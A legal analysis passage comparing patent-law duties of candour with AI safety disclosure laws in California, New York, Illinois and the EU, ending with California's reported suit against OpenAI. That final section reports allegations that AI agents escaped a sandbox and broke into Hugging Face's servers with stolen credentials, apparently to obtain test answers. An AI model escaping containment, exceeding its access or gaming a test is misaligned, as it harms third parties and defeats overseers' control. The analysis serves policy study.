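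The declaration gave the examiner, Shay, the evidence he had asked for. Without it, Pope's remarks would have been a lawyer's reading of a document that Shay could read for himself. Because of the declaration, the finding also covered Sanghera, even though he had given Pope the briefs. Judge Alsup treated the declaration as misleading because of what it left out, and did not need the exception for egregious misconduct. That exception would have been hard to apply because Sanghera had sworn to an opinion about what other people would have thought fourteen years earlier, and such an opinion is seldom unmistakably false.

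The reversal of position mattered most as evidence of what Sanghera and Pope knew. Abbott was free to argue for a new reading of an old sentence, and under the 2011 test a contradiction no longer makes a document material by itself. An applicant who overlooks a stranger's article can plausibly say that he missed its importance. But Sanghera had helped write the European arguments and Pope had read them, so neither could claim to be unaware that the patent's owner had once argued the opposite.

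## What AI laws already require developers to report truthfully

A court refused to enforce Abbott's patent because two people had deliberately withheld documents they had a duty to disclose. No AI law in the United States imposes a duty that broad on developers. California, New York and Illinois instead prohibit false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to report specific facts. The European Union can fine developers that give its regulator incomplete answers, and lying to the US government is a federal crime. A developer that says nothing about a bad test result may break several of these laws or none, depending mainly on why it ran the test and what else it has said.

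### Three states, one template

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It followed a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of that law also takes effect at the start of 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin a year later.

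The three laws share most of their wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as an emerging common model for state regulation. All three define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have more duties, and only they face civil penalties for false statements.

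The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children would therefore usually fall outside these laws, though other laws might cover it.

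### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI legislation, 2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, using outside evaluators, and managing risks from models that its own staff use. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

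A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer only has to include basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card.

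The requirement to summarise results is the closest these laws come to a duty to disclose bad news, but it covers only assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, and it leaves the level of detail largely to the developer. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for California legislators shortly before the bill passed, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

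Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. SB 53 therefore requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must send it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York and Illinois have similar rules, but a developer there needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

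None of the three statutes specifies what an internal-use summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It proposed that developers report the capabilities of the models they use internally, the tasks those models perform, the safeguards around them and the rules for staff who use them. One suggested question is whether the developer has tried to make the model fool its monitors. A developer could currently leave that out of its summary without clearly breaking any rule. California also keeps these summaries confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the developer says in public.

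Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident excludes most near misses. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

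Under all three laws, a developer that learns more after reporting an incident "may file an amended report" but is not required to. A patent applicant who discovers a damaging document a year after filing must disclose it if the claim it affects is still pending.

Unlike the other two states' laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. The developer then publishes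 a redacted copy and sends it to the state.

The access to unredacted material matters because all three laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the original text for five years. But neither California's statute nor New York's provides for routine checks of the originals by anyone outside the company. California's bill once included audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before it passed.

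### The ban on misleading statements

The three states prohibit dishonest statements in almost identical language. A frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its safety framework.

This ban extends beyond safety filings, so a developer could breach it by misrepresenting a catastrophic risk in a blog post, a press release or an answer to a legislative committee. The patent duty is narrower in this respect, because it covers dealings with the Patent Office and would not ordinarily apply to a company's advertising.

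The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exception would probably protect a developer that announced its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, relying on a competent test that later turned out to have had a hidden software fault. If the executives sincerely believed the announcement but had never read three warnings from their own testers, they may have acted in good faith, though a court could well find the statement unreasonable.

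The *Therasense* test requires specific intent. The AI laws are stricter on this point because the state attorney general need not prove any intent. However, none of them specifies who must prove that a statement was or was not reasonable, and none defines "materially".

California's legislators added the good-faith exception while narrowing the bill in response to its opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved assessments of internal-use risk from public disclosure to confidential summaries. The exception has a reasonable purpose, since scientists disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities and a law that punished every honest mistake would discourage developers from publishing their conclusions. But it protects only statements. A large developer that leaves a required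 item out of its transparency report commits the separate violation of failing to publish a compliant document, for which the text provides no good-faith defence.

### Half-truths and pure omissions

Even a broad ban on misleading statements may still permit silence. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids in bulk, including a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%.

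Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), a federal securities regulation. The rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make "statements made" misleading. A separate regulation, Item 303, requires companies to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their revenue. Moab argued that Macquarie's failure to make a disclosure required by Item 303 was enough to win under Rule 10b-5(b).

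The justices unanimously disagreed. They distinguished a half-truth, an accurate statement that leaves out critical information, from a pure omission, in which the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. Rule 10b-5(b) covers only half-truths, because a court must identify a statement before it can ask whether a missing fact made it misleading. In an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor, quoted by SCOTUSblog, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention the cake at all.

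Moab made the good point in reply that investors know companies must report important trends, so they may reasonably take silence to mean that there is nothing to report. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that accepting this argument would remove the words "statements made" from the rule and turn a law against fraud into a general disclosure law. It contrasted the rule with section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which expressly creates liability when a company leaves a required fact out of the registration statement it files before selling securities.

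The state AI laws resemble Rule 10b-5(b), since they prohibit misleading statements and do not mention omissions. A court that followed *Macquarie* would therefore look for a statement by the developer. If a system card reports that "our tests found no meaningful help with biological weapons" and leaves out the one test that did, the card is a half-truth. A card that does not discuss biological weapons would be a pure omission, which the ban would probably not cover. However, *Macquarie* concerns a federal regulation, and state courts are free to read their own statutes differently.

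Some AI bills have explicitly covered omissions. According to a summary in the National Law Review, an earlier version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the Act. The final text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has neither "knowingly" nor "omissions". These changes made it easier to prove a violation by a careless developer, but they also removed the wording that most clearly covered silence. A developer could argue that the legislature meant to exclude omissions, though the state could answer that it was only copying California's wording. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have left less room for argument by making it a violation "to omit a material fact" from a certification about a developer's agreement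 with a federal agency.

A ban on misleading statements may also encourage developers to say less, because a developer that publishes no conclusion about biological weapons cannot publish a misleading one. A duty to volunteer adverse facts removes that option, but it requires the developer to judge which facts matter and can lead it to send the regulator too much information, as happened with patent applications.

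The state laws partly avoid this problem by combining the ban with lists of required disclosures. Similarly, in *Macquarie*, the Securities and Exchange Commission could still enforce Item 303 even though private investors could not use Rule 10b-5(b) to do so. A state attorney general can penalise a large developer for omitting a result without showing that the omission made anything else misleading, but only if that result is on the list.

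### The European and federal rules

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must also include their evaluation results in their technical documentation, which the European Commission can request.

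Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to such a request. The word "incomplete" covers an answer that is accurate but leaves something out, so the Commission need not show that the omission turned another statement into a half-truth. But it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

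This rule applies only when the regulator requests information. A provider that has received no request has not broken it, although it may have broken another part of the Act by keeping inadequate documentation. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further by requiring signatories to send model reports to the Commission. Charnock and colleagues noted that these reports must describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing other models. The code does not specify how much detail to give.

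In the United States, *18 U.S. Code § 1001* makes it a crime to deceive the federal government about a material fact. It applies to anyone, under oath or not, in any matter within the jurisdiction of a federal agency, Congress or the courts. Declarations filed with the Patent Office normally carry a warning that refers to it. An individual ordinarily faces a fine and up to five years in prison. The statute would cover a developer's employee who lied to federal officials testing a model, but it would not ordinarily cover a report sent only to a California agency.

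The federal statute covers concealment as well as false statements, but only concealment "by any trick, scheme, or device". The person must also act knowingly and willfully, so carelessness is not enough. Courts have generally required a legal duty to disclose before they treat silence as concealment. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned an official's concealment convictions. He had left out relevant facts when he asked government ethics advisers about a golf trip with a lobbyist, but no specific rule required him to volunteer them. The statute therefore does not create a duty of candour for AI developers, though it could punish someone who schemed to evade a disclosure duty imposed by another law.

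All three state laws let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by complying with a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent or stricter. If a federal agency adopted such a standard and received the reports, false statements in them could become federal crimes.

The table sets these laws beside Rule 56.

| Law | Who is bound | Which documents | Do omissions count? | State of mind | Who receives the filing | Maximum penalty |
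|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with penalties only for large ones | Frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports; the ban also covers other statements about catastrophic risk | If a required item is missing or a statement becomes misleading | No intent needed, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
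| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as California | Same as California | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as New York, plus audit reports from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California | The public, the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
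| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, incident reports and answers to requests | Yes, if an answer to a request is incomplete | Intent or negligence | The European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| 18 USC 1001 | Anyone | Any statement or document in a federal matter | Concealment by a trick, scheme or device, generally where there is a duty to disclose | Knowing and willful | Any branch of the federal government | Ordinarily five years in prison, plus a fine |
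| Rule 56, as courts enforce it | Inventors, attorneys and others associated with a patent application | Information material to the application | Yes | Knowledge of the information; specific intent to deceive before a court will act | The Patent Office | Loss of the whole patent |

New York and Illinois also impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in the statement of ownership and contacts, which identifies the company but contains nothing about how safe its models are.

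### A bad test result that the developer leaves out

Suppose a large developer tests whether its new model helps people without scientific training grow a dangerous virus. In one experiment, participants who use the model do far better than those who do not. The developer releases the model without mentioning the experiment in its system card or any other filing.

California's law covers the omission if the developer ran the experiment as part of the risk assessment in its safety framework, because the transparency report had to summarise the results of that assessment and left this one out. The developer might argue that a summary need not mention every experiment. That argument would be plausible for a minor test that agreed with the others, but weak for one that pointed to the danger the assessment was meant to measure. The same rule will apply in New York and Illinois from January 2027,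 although Illinois will not itself require a framework until 2028.

If a researcher at the company instead ran the experiment out of curiosity, outside the framework, the transparency report does not have to include it. But if the system card assures readers that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, omitting the result probably makes that assurance a half-truth, and the ban applies. If the card makes no such claim, the developer has probably broken none of the three state laws by staying silent. Since developers write their own frameworks, they have some control over which results they must disclose.

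The other reporting duties do little to fill this gap. The experiment concerned what customers might do with the model, so it does not clearly belong in a summary of risks from internal use. Nobody was hurt, so the developer has no incident to report. An employee whose job includes managing these risks could tell the state, and all three states protect such employees to some extent. But that protection does not oblige the company to disclose anything. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might come across the result, but the auditor would be checking whether the developer had complied with the Act, and leaving out such an experiment may be compliant.

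If the European Commission requested all the developer's evaluation results concerning biological weapons, leaving out the experiment would make the reply incomplete, and the Commission could fine the developer even if the omission was negligent. Without a request, the Commission would have to show that the missing result breached another duty, such as the requirement to document evaluations. The American federal statute would not ordinarily apply if the developer had told the federal government nothing and had no duty to disclose anything.

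Under a rule modelled on Rule 56, the developer would have to disclose the experiment's result if the people responsible for the filing knew of it and it was material, even if the experiment belonged to no framework and no official had asked about it. A result that contradicted the developer's case for releasing the model would very likely be material, just as a better plastic-coated fibre would have been for Curtiss. Patent applicants have to volunteer such information even if they never mention the subject it concerns.

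New York could move partway towards this without a new statute. The New York State Senate text authorises the office that administers the RAISE Act to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office might, for example, require large developers to disclose any known result that contradicts the conclusions of a transparency report. Developers could challenge such a rule as exceeding what the legislature authorised, particularly since the final Act no longer mentions omissions.

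Rule 56 would nevertheless be more lenient than California's law towards careless omissions if courts enforced it as they do for patents. Suppose the virus experiment was part of the developer's framework and an employee carelessly left it out of the system card. California could seek a penalty for an incomplete transparency report, but a patent attorney who made the same kind of mistake would not have committed inequitable conduct.

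## Withheld documents and test results: which omissions are material

A rule like Rule 56 would require a developer to disclose a bad test result only if the result was material, so the scope of the duty depends on how the law defines "material". American patent law has used three definitions since 1977. The worst omissions usually count as material under all of them. The definitions differ on facts that an official would have wanted to know but that would not have changed the decision. Many of the results a developer might leave out of a safety filing are probably of this kind.

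### Three tests

The reasonable-examiner test, which the Patent Office wrote into Rule 56 in 1977, is the broadest of the three tests for materiality. Under it, information was material if a reasonable examiner would probably have considered it important in deciding whether to grant the patent. Since 1992 Rule 56 has instead covered information that would defeat a claim if the applicant offered no reply, and information that contradicts a position the applicant takes. Under the but-for test, which the courts have generally applied since *Therasense*, information is material only if the Office would have refused a claim had it known the truth.

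Suppose an inventor applies for a patent on a glue that holds at 200°C and tells the examiner that every earlier glue failed above 150°C. The inventor has kept back three documents:

- An old catalogue describes a glue with the same ingredients. The examiner would have refused the claim on seeing it, so the catalogue is material under all three tests.
- A laboratory report shows that an earlier glue with quite different ingredients held at 170°C. The inventor might well have received the patent anyway, so the report may fail the but-for test. But it contradicts what the inventor told the examiner, which makes it material under Rule 56 and the reasonable-examiner test.
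- A letter from a rival firm mentions that its chemists are trying the same new ingredient. The letter neither defeats the claim nor contradicts anything the inventor has said. An examiner might still think it important in judging whether the idea was obvious, so it could be material under the reasonable-examiner test alone.

### A selection of weedkiller results

In *Monsanto v. Rohm and Haas* (1972), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a case in which Monsanto had submitted its favourable test results and withheld others. Monsanto wanted a patent on propanil, a chemical that kills weeds without harming rice. The Office had refused its 1957 and 1961 applications, which covered large groups of compounds that included propanil. In 1967 Monsanto applied for propanil alone.

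The examiner objected that propanil was obvious because a known compound, 3,4-DCAA, had almost the same structure, differing by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. The law presumed that such a close relative was obvious unless the applicant showed that it had useful and unexpected properties that the older compound lacked.

Monsanto responded with an affidavit from Robert Husted, who had tested propanil and related compounds on 20 plant species at three doses. The affidavit covered 11 species at one dose, two pounds per acre. In those results, propanil killed or severely injured nine of the 11 species, while ten other compounds, including 3,4-DCAA, had little or no effect. Monsanto gave the Office 110 of Husted's 899 results, about 12%. One omitted result showed that 3,4-DCAA, like propanil, killed pigweed completely at two pounds per acre.

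The Office granted the patent in 1968, and Monsanto sued Rohm and Haas the next year. The trial judge found that the affidavit contained no false statement and was "accurate so far as it goes", but that Monsanto had composed it of half-truths and meant it to mislead. The Third Circuit agreed, two to one. Monsanto argued that it had only put its best foot forward, an argument a judge in Texas had accepted in a similar case. The Third Circuit rejected it because a reader would take the affidavit for a full account of the testing, so by withholding the other results Monsanto had in effect told the Office that the account was complete.

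Judge Kalodner dissented, partly because nobody had proved that the Office would have refused the patent if it had seen all the results. The *Therasense* majority would later require that kind of proof. The omitted results would clearly be material under the present Rule 56, since they contradicted Monsanto's claim that related compounds did little to weeds. The case for but-for materiality is also strong, because the examiner allowed the patent only after reading the affidavit. However, Monsanto could have argued that propanil was still the better weedkiller overall. It is also not obvious that the exception for egregious misconduct would apply, since every figure in Husted's affidavit was true.

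The patent scholar Irving Kayton also criticised the decision, arguing in 1974 that the examiner could have found the missing information in Monsanto's own earlier applications, which the law presumes an examiner has read. His co-author Richard Stern disagreed, and thought that relying on such presumptions fell far short of the candour applicants owe. Stern's view is more persuasive, at least where the examiner has little time. A developer could make Kayton's argument about an omitted test result that had appeared two years earlier in the appendix to another model's system card.

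### Notes from a conference poster

Monsanto was the accuser in a later case about internal notes, *Monsanto Company v. Bayer Bioscience N.V.* (2008). Judge Gajarsa upheld a finding that Bayer had deceived the Office about a patent on insect-resistant plants. Bayer's predecessor had engineered plants to make Bt toxin, a bacterial protein that kills certain insects. Plants had trouble producing the full-length protein, so the company used a shortened gene.

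In March 1994 the examiner rejected the claims, partly because of a 1985 conference abstract by Wayne Barnes. Barnes had reported that the "second half" of the toxin gene was unnecessary and that the rest still produced a working insecticide. Bayer replied that half must mean exactly half, which would leave a protein too short to be toxic. It also told the examiner that Barnes had provided no concrete evidence, noting that he had written only that the shortened gene "may" be inserted into the DNA used to carry genes into plants and "should" work there.

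Bayer had better information in its own files. One of its employees, Celestina Mariani, had copied down the diagrams from Barnes's poster at the conference. She noted that his shortened protein was larger than Bayer's literal reading allowed, that it killed insects when he applied it to plants in drops, and that he had already built the gene and inserted it into the carrier DNA. Her notes circulated widely among Bayer's researchers. Wouter Meulemanns, who was responsible for the application, saw them and discussed them with Mariani, but the company never gave them to the examiner.

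The Federal Circuit held that the notes were material because they directly contradicted Bayer's arguments. Bayer's strained reading of the abstract was perhaps plausible to someone who had only the abstract, but not to someone who had also read the notes. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether the notes would have defeated the claims. They also observed that information could be material without meeting the Rule 56 standard if a reasonable examiner would have thought it important.

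Gajarsa added that companies need not submit every internal document that might be relevant, but Mariani's notes became material because of what Bayer chose to argue. Bayer could not excuse itself by saying the notes were hard to follow, because the duty applied to the information in them. If the examiner would have needed a statement from Mariani to understand the notes, Bayer should have supplied one.

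The same principle would limit what an AI developer had to hand over. Suppose a researcher writes in an internal message that a model seems to recognise when it is in a test. The message matters a great deal if the developer relies on that test in the system card as evidence that the model behaves honestly, and much less if it does not.

The outcome in *Bayer* is less certain under the but-for test. The trial judge found that the notes would have established a prima facie case against the claims. But Mariani had also written that Barnes's gene was "not toxic if it is in leaves", and Bayer could have used that remark to argue that Barnes had not made the idea work in plants. Gajarsa, Bryson and Dyk, the three judges who decided the case, all dissented when the full court adopted the but-for test in 2011.

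### The dispute over the but-for test

Judge Bryson's strongest argument in the main *Therasense* dissent concerned incentives. He warned that "an open door may tempt a saint", as Noonan (2011) recounted on the blog Patent Docs. Suppose an applicant knows that someone else may have used the invention first. If the applicant keeps quiet and nobody finds out, the patent survives. If someone does find out, a court applying the but-for test will punish the silence only if the earlier use would have defeated a claim, and the applicant had no right to that claim anyway. Bryson concluded that the applicant has little to lose by deceit.

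Bryson's dissent somewhat understates the risk of withholding information. A finding of inequitable conduct makes the whole patent unenforceable, including its valid claims, as Abbott discovered, and it can lead to an award of legal fees. Noonan also thought the dissent ignored how unlikely most patent practitioners are to deliberately risk their careers. But Bryson was right that the threat is weak when the withheld information would probably not have changed the patent office's decision.

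Bryson also argued that the Patent Office knows best what its examiners need. The Office had rejected a but-for test in 1992 because it expected to receive too little information and feared that the first meaningful examination of a patent would then take place in court. In its brief in *Therasense*, it told the Federal Circuit that it could not realistically enforce the duty through its own disciplinary system. It has five years to bring charges, seldom learns of a deception in that time, and lacks the resources to investigate.

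The dissenters found no but-for test in the three founding Supreme Court cases either. In *Hazel-Atlas*, the justices had declined to measure how much the ghostwritten article influenced the Patent Office, because Hartford's own people had thought it important enough to fake. Bryson compared patent applicants with company insiders, who know things that even a diligent investor could not discover. Under securities law, a fact that insiders must disclose is material if a reasonable investor might have considered it important. Investors need not prove that knowing the fact would have changed their decision.

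The majority replied that the founding cases all involved bribery, perjury or fabricated evidence, which the exception for egregious misconduct would still cover. It thought copyright law was a closer comparison than securities law. Under the Copyright Act, the owner of an inaccurate registration can still sue unless the Copyright Office would have refused the registration had it known of the error.

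The Federal Circuit majority's main objection was that Rule 56 covered too much. It explained that, under one half of the rule, an applicant who says an invention was not obvious has taken a position, and a challenger could then call almost anything related to obviousness inconsistent with it. The other half disregards any reply the applicant might make. A court could therefore punish an applicant for withholding a document that the examiner would have agreed was irrelevant after a short explanation. The majority expected applicants under such a broad test to keep flooding examiners with documents.

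The objection about obviousness is good when the applicant's position is vague, but weaker when the applicant has said something specific, as Monsanto did about related compounds and Bayer did about the abstract. A court could avoid much of the problem by limiting the rule to specific statements of fact. Bryson's solution was instead to require challengers to prove specific intent, as the majority did. He thought this alone would deal with the flood of documents, and the Office told the court that it agreed.

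Judge O'Malley proposed a compromise that no other judge joined. She would have treated conduct as material if it passed the but-for test, if it made a statement of fact false or misleading, including by omission, or if it was so offensive that it wholly undermined the integrity of the application process. Her test would therefore cover Husted's affidavit without requiring anyone to guess what the examiner would have done. It might suit AI safety filings better than the majority's test, since a court can decide whether a statement is misleading even when no official had a decision to make.

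### The Patent Office has not changed Rule 56

On 21 July 2011, less than two months after losing the argument in *Therasense*, the Office proposed to adopt the court's test, but it never completed the change. According to USPTO's *Revision of the Duty to Disclose Information in Patent Applications* (2016), the Office started again with a new proposal because so much time had passed since the comment period closed.

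The new proposal also used the but-for test. Mintz's *Changes to the “But-For” Standard For Materiality* (2016) quoted the Office's aim of harmonising its standard with the courts'. In March 2026 the Office's manual of examining procedure still described the change as not yet final (USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure*), and in June 2026 the eCFR's text of the rule still contained the 1992 definition.

Rule 56, as the Office wrote it, therefore imposes a broader duty on American applicants than the courts enforce. The inventor of the glue would violate the rule by deliberately hiding the report about 170°C, but could probably still enforce the patent. A legislature borrowing the duty for AI developers would have to decide which version to copy.

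### Five test runs and one average

The choice of materiality standard would matter even for a simple test result. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The model's answers vary, so the developer runs the test five times and gets scores of 31%, 34%, 38%, 47% and 56%. The safety filing reports only the average, 41.2%. The but-for test needs an official decision to apply to, so suppose also that an official must approve the release of any model without the extra safeguards.

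The developer correctly calculated the average from all five results, whereas Monsanto left out most of its results. The developer would have acted more like Monsanto if it had dropped the highest score and reported the average of the other four, 37.5%, as though it had run the test only four times.

But the average does not show how much the scores varied, and with only five runs it is a rough estimate. If the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is about 28.5% to 53.9%, so the long-run average could be above the danger threshold. An official who sees only "41.2%" cannot calculate this interval or know that one of the five runs exceeded the threshold.

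The individual scores are very likely material if we apply the reasonable-examiner test with the official in the examiner's place. A reasonable official would want to know about the 56% and would probably ask for more runs before deciding.

The answer under Rule 56 is less certain because it depends on what the developer has argued. The 56% score contradicts a filing that says the model stayed below the threshold throughout testing, but the five scores are consistent with a filing that says only that the average was below it. The official could reply that the developer reported the average to argue that the model did not need extra safeguards, and that the 56% score undermines this argument. That is a reasonable reading of the rule, but a developer's lawyer would contest it.

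Under the but-for test, the answer depends on how the framework applies the threshold:

- If the threshold applies to the average, the official would probably have approved the release even after seeing all five scores, so the omission is immaterial. The best estimate is still below 50%, and the official would need to find it more likely than not that the model was over the line.
- If the threshold applies to any single run, the official would have refused. The omission is then material under the but-for test, and under the other two as well.
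- If the framework does not specify, a court has to guess how the official would have read it. Whoever accuses the developer has to prove materiality, so the developer benefits from having written a vague framework.

A regulator could avoid most of this argument by requiring developers to report the number of runs and the highest and lowest scores. An official who knew that the scores ranged from 31% to 56% would learn little from the other three scores.

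### California's complaint against OpenAI

A dispute about undisclosed results began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its models had carried out in July. The attack involved AI agents, software that uses AI models and tools to complete tasks with little human direction. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be isolated. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

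Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported, citing the complaint, that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said its investigation indicated that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

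The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strong monitoring and secure sandboxes. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company discovered it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

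The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint's title page cites the statutes behind these claims but not SB 53, so the case may not test that law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court order stopping the alleged practices and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. He also wants OpenAI to repay money that others lost and, according to Xinhua, to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

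Part of the complaint concerns what OpenAI has told the state and the public about other incidents. The California Attorney General alleges that the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". According to Xinhua's account of the filing, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state has yet to prove any of these allegations.

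OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. The statements Boone and Smalley quoted do not address the difference between 80 and 27.

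OpenAI had also started a voluntary disclosure process two months before the lawsuit. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company published six more cases on 16 September. It promised to report straightforward incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other companies, could take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was doing this voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

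If both figures are right, more than 50 incidents were unknown to the public. But the two figures may be based on different ways of counting. A company might describe a week of related escapes as one incident in a public report and as several in a reply to investigators. Some of the undisclosed incidents may also have been under investigation at the time.

The total number of incidents would probably be material under the reasonable-examiner test, because an official judging whether a sandbox works would draw a different conclusion from 80 failures than from 27. Whether each omitted incident is material by itself depends on what happened. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases holding health information, which any official would want to know about. An agent briefly opening a forbidden web page is less important.

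Under Rule 56 a court would ask whether the missing incidents contradict a position OpenAI had taken. They would if OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its agents closely while knowing that some had escaped unnoticed. A similar incident after July added less to what people already knew, because the company had by then publicly admitted that its controls had failed. The missing incidents would also directly contradict any claim that the 27 incidents it disclosed were a complete list. If OpenAI offered the 27 as examples, the state would need something like the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Rohm and Haas*, that someone who discloses part of the results implies that there are no others worth mentioning.

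The but-for test is hard to apply here because the complaint does not allege that OpenAI needed anyone's permission to run its experiments. A court could ask whether officials would have intervened earlier, or whether Hugging Face would have strengthened its defences, if OpenAI had disclosed every incident, but it would be guessing about decisions that nobody had to make. California can avoid this difficulty because courts applying the fraud part of the Unfair Competition Law generally ask whether a practice is likely to deceive the public, which is closer to the reasonable-examiner test.

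The alleged refusal to supply details raises a different problem from the missing incidents. All three patent tests deal mainly with information the official does not know exists. Here the attorney general knows there were more than 80 incidents and can ask a court to enforce his subpoenas. A penalty for incomplete answers, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would suit this part of the dispute better than any definition of materiality.

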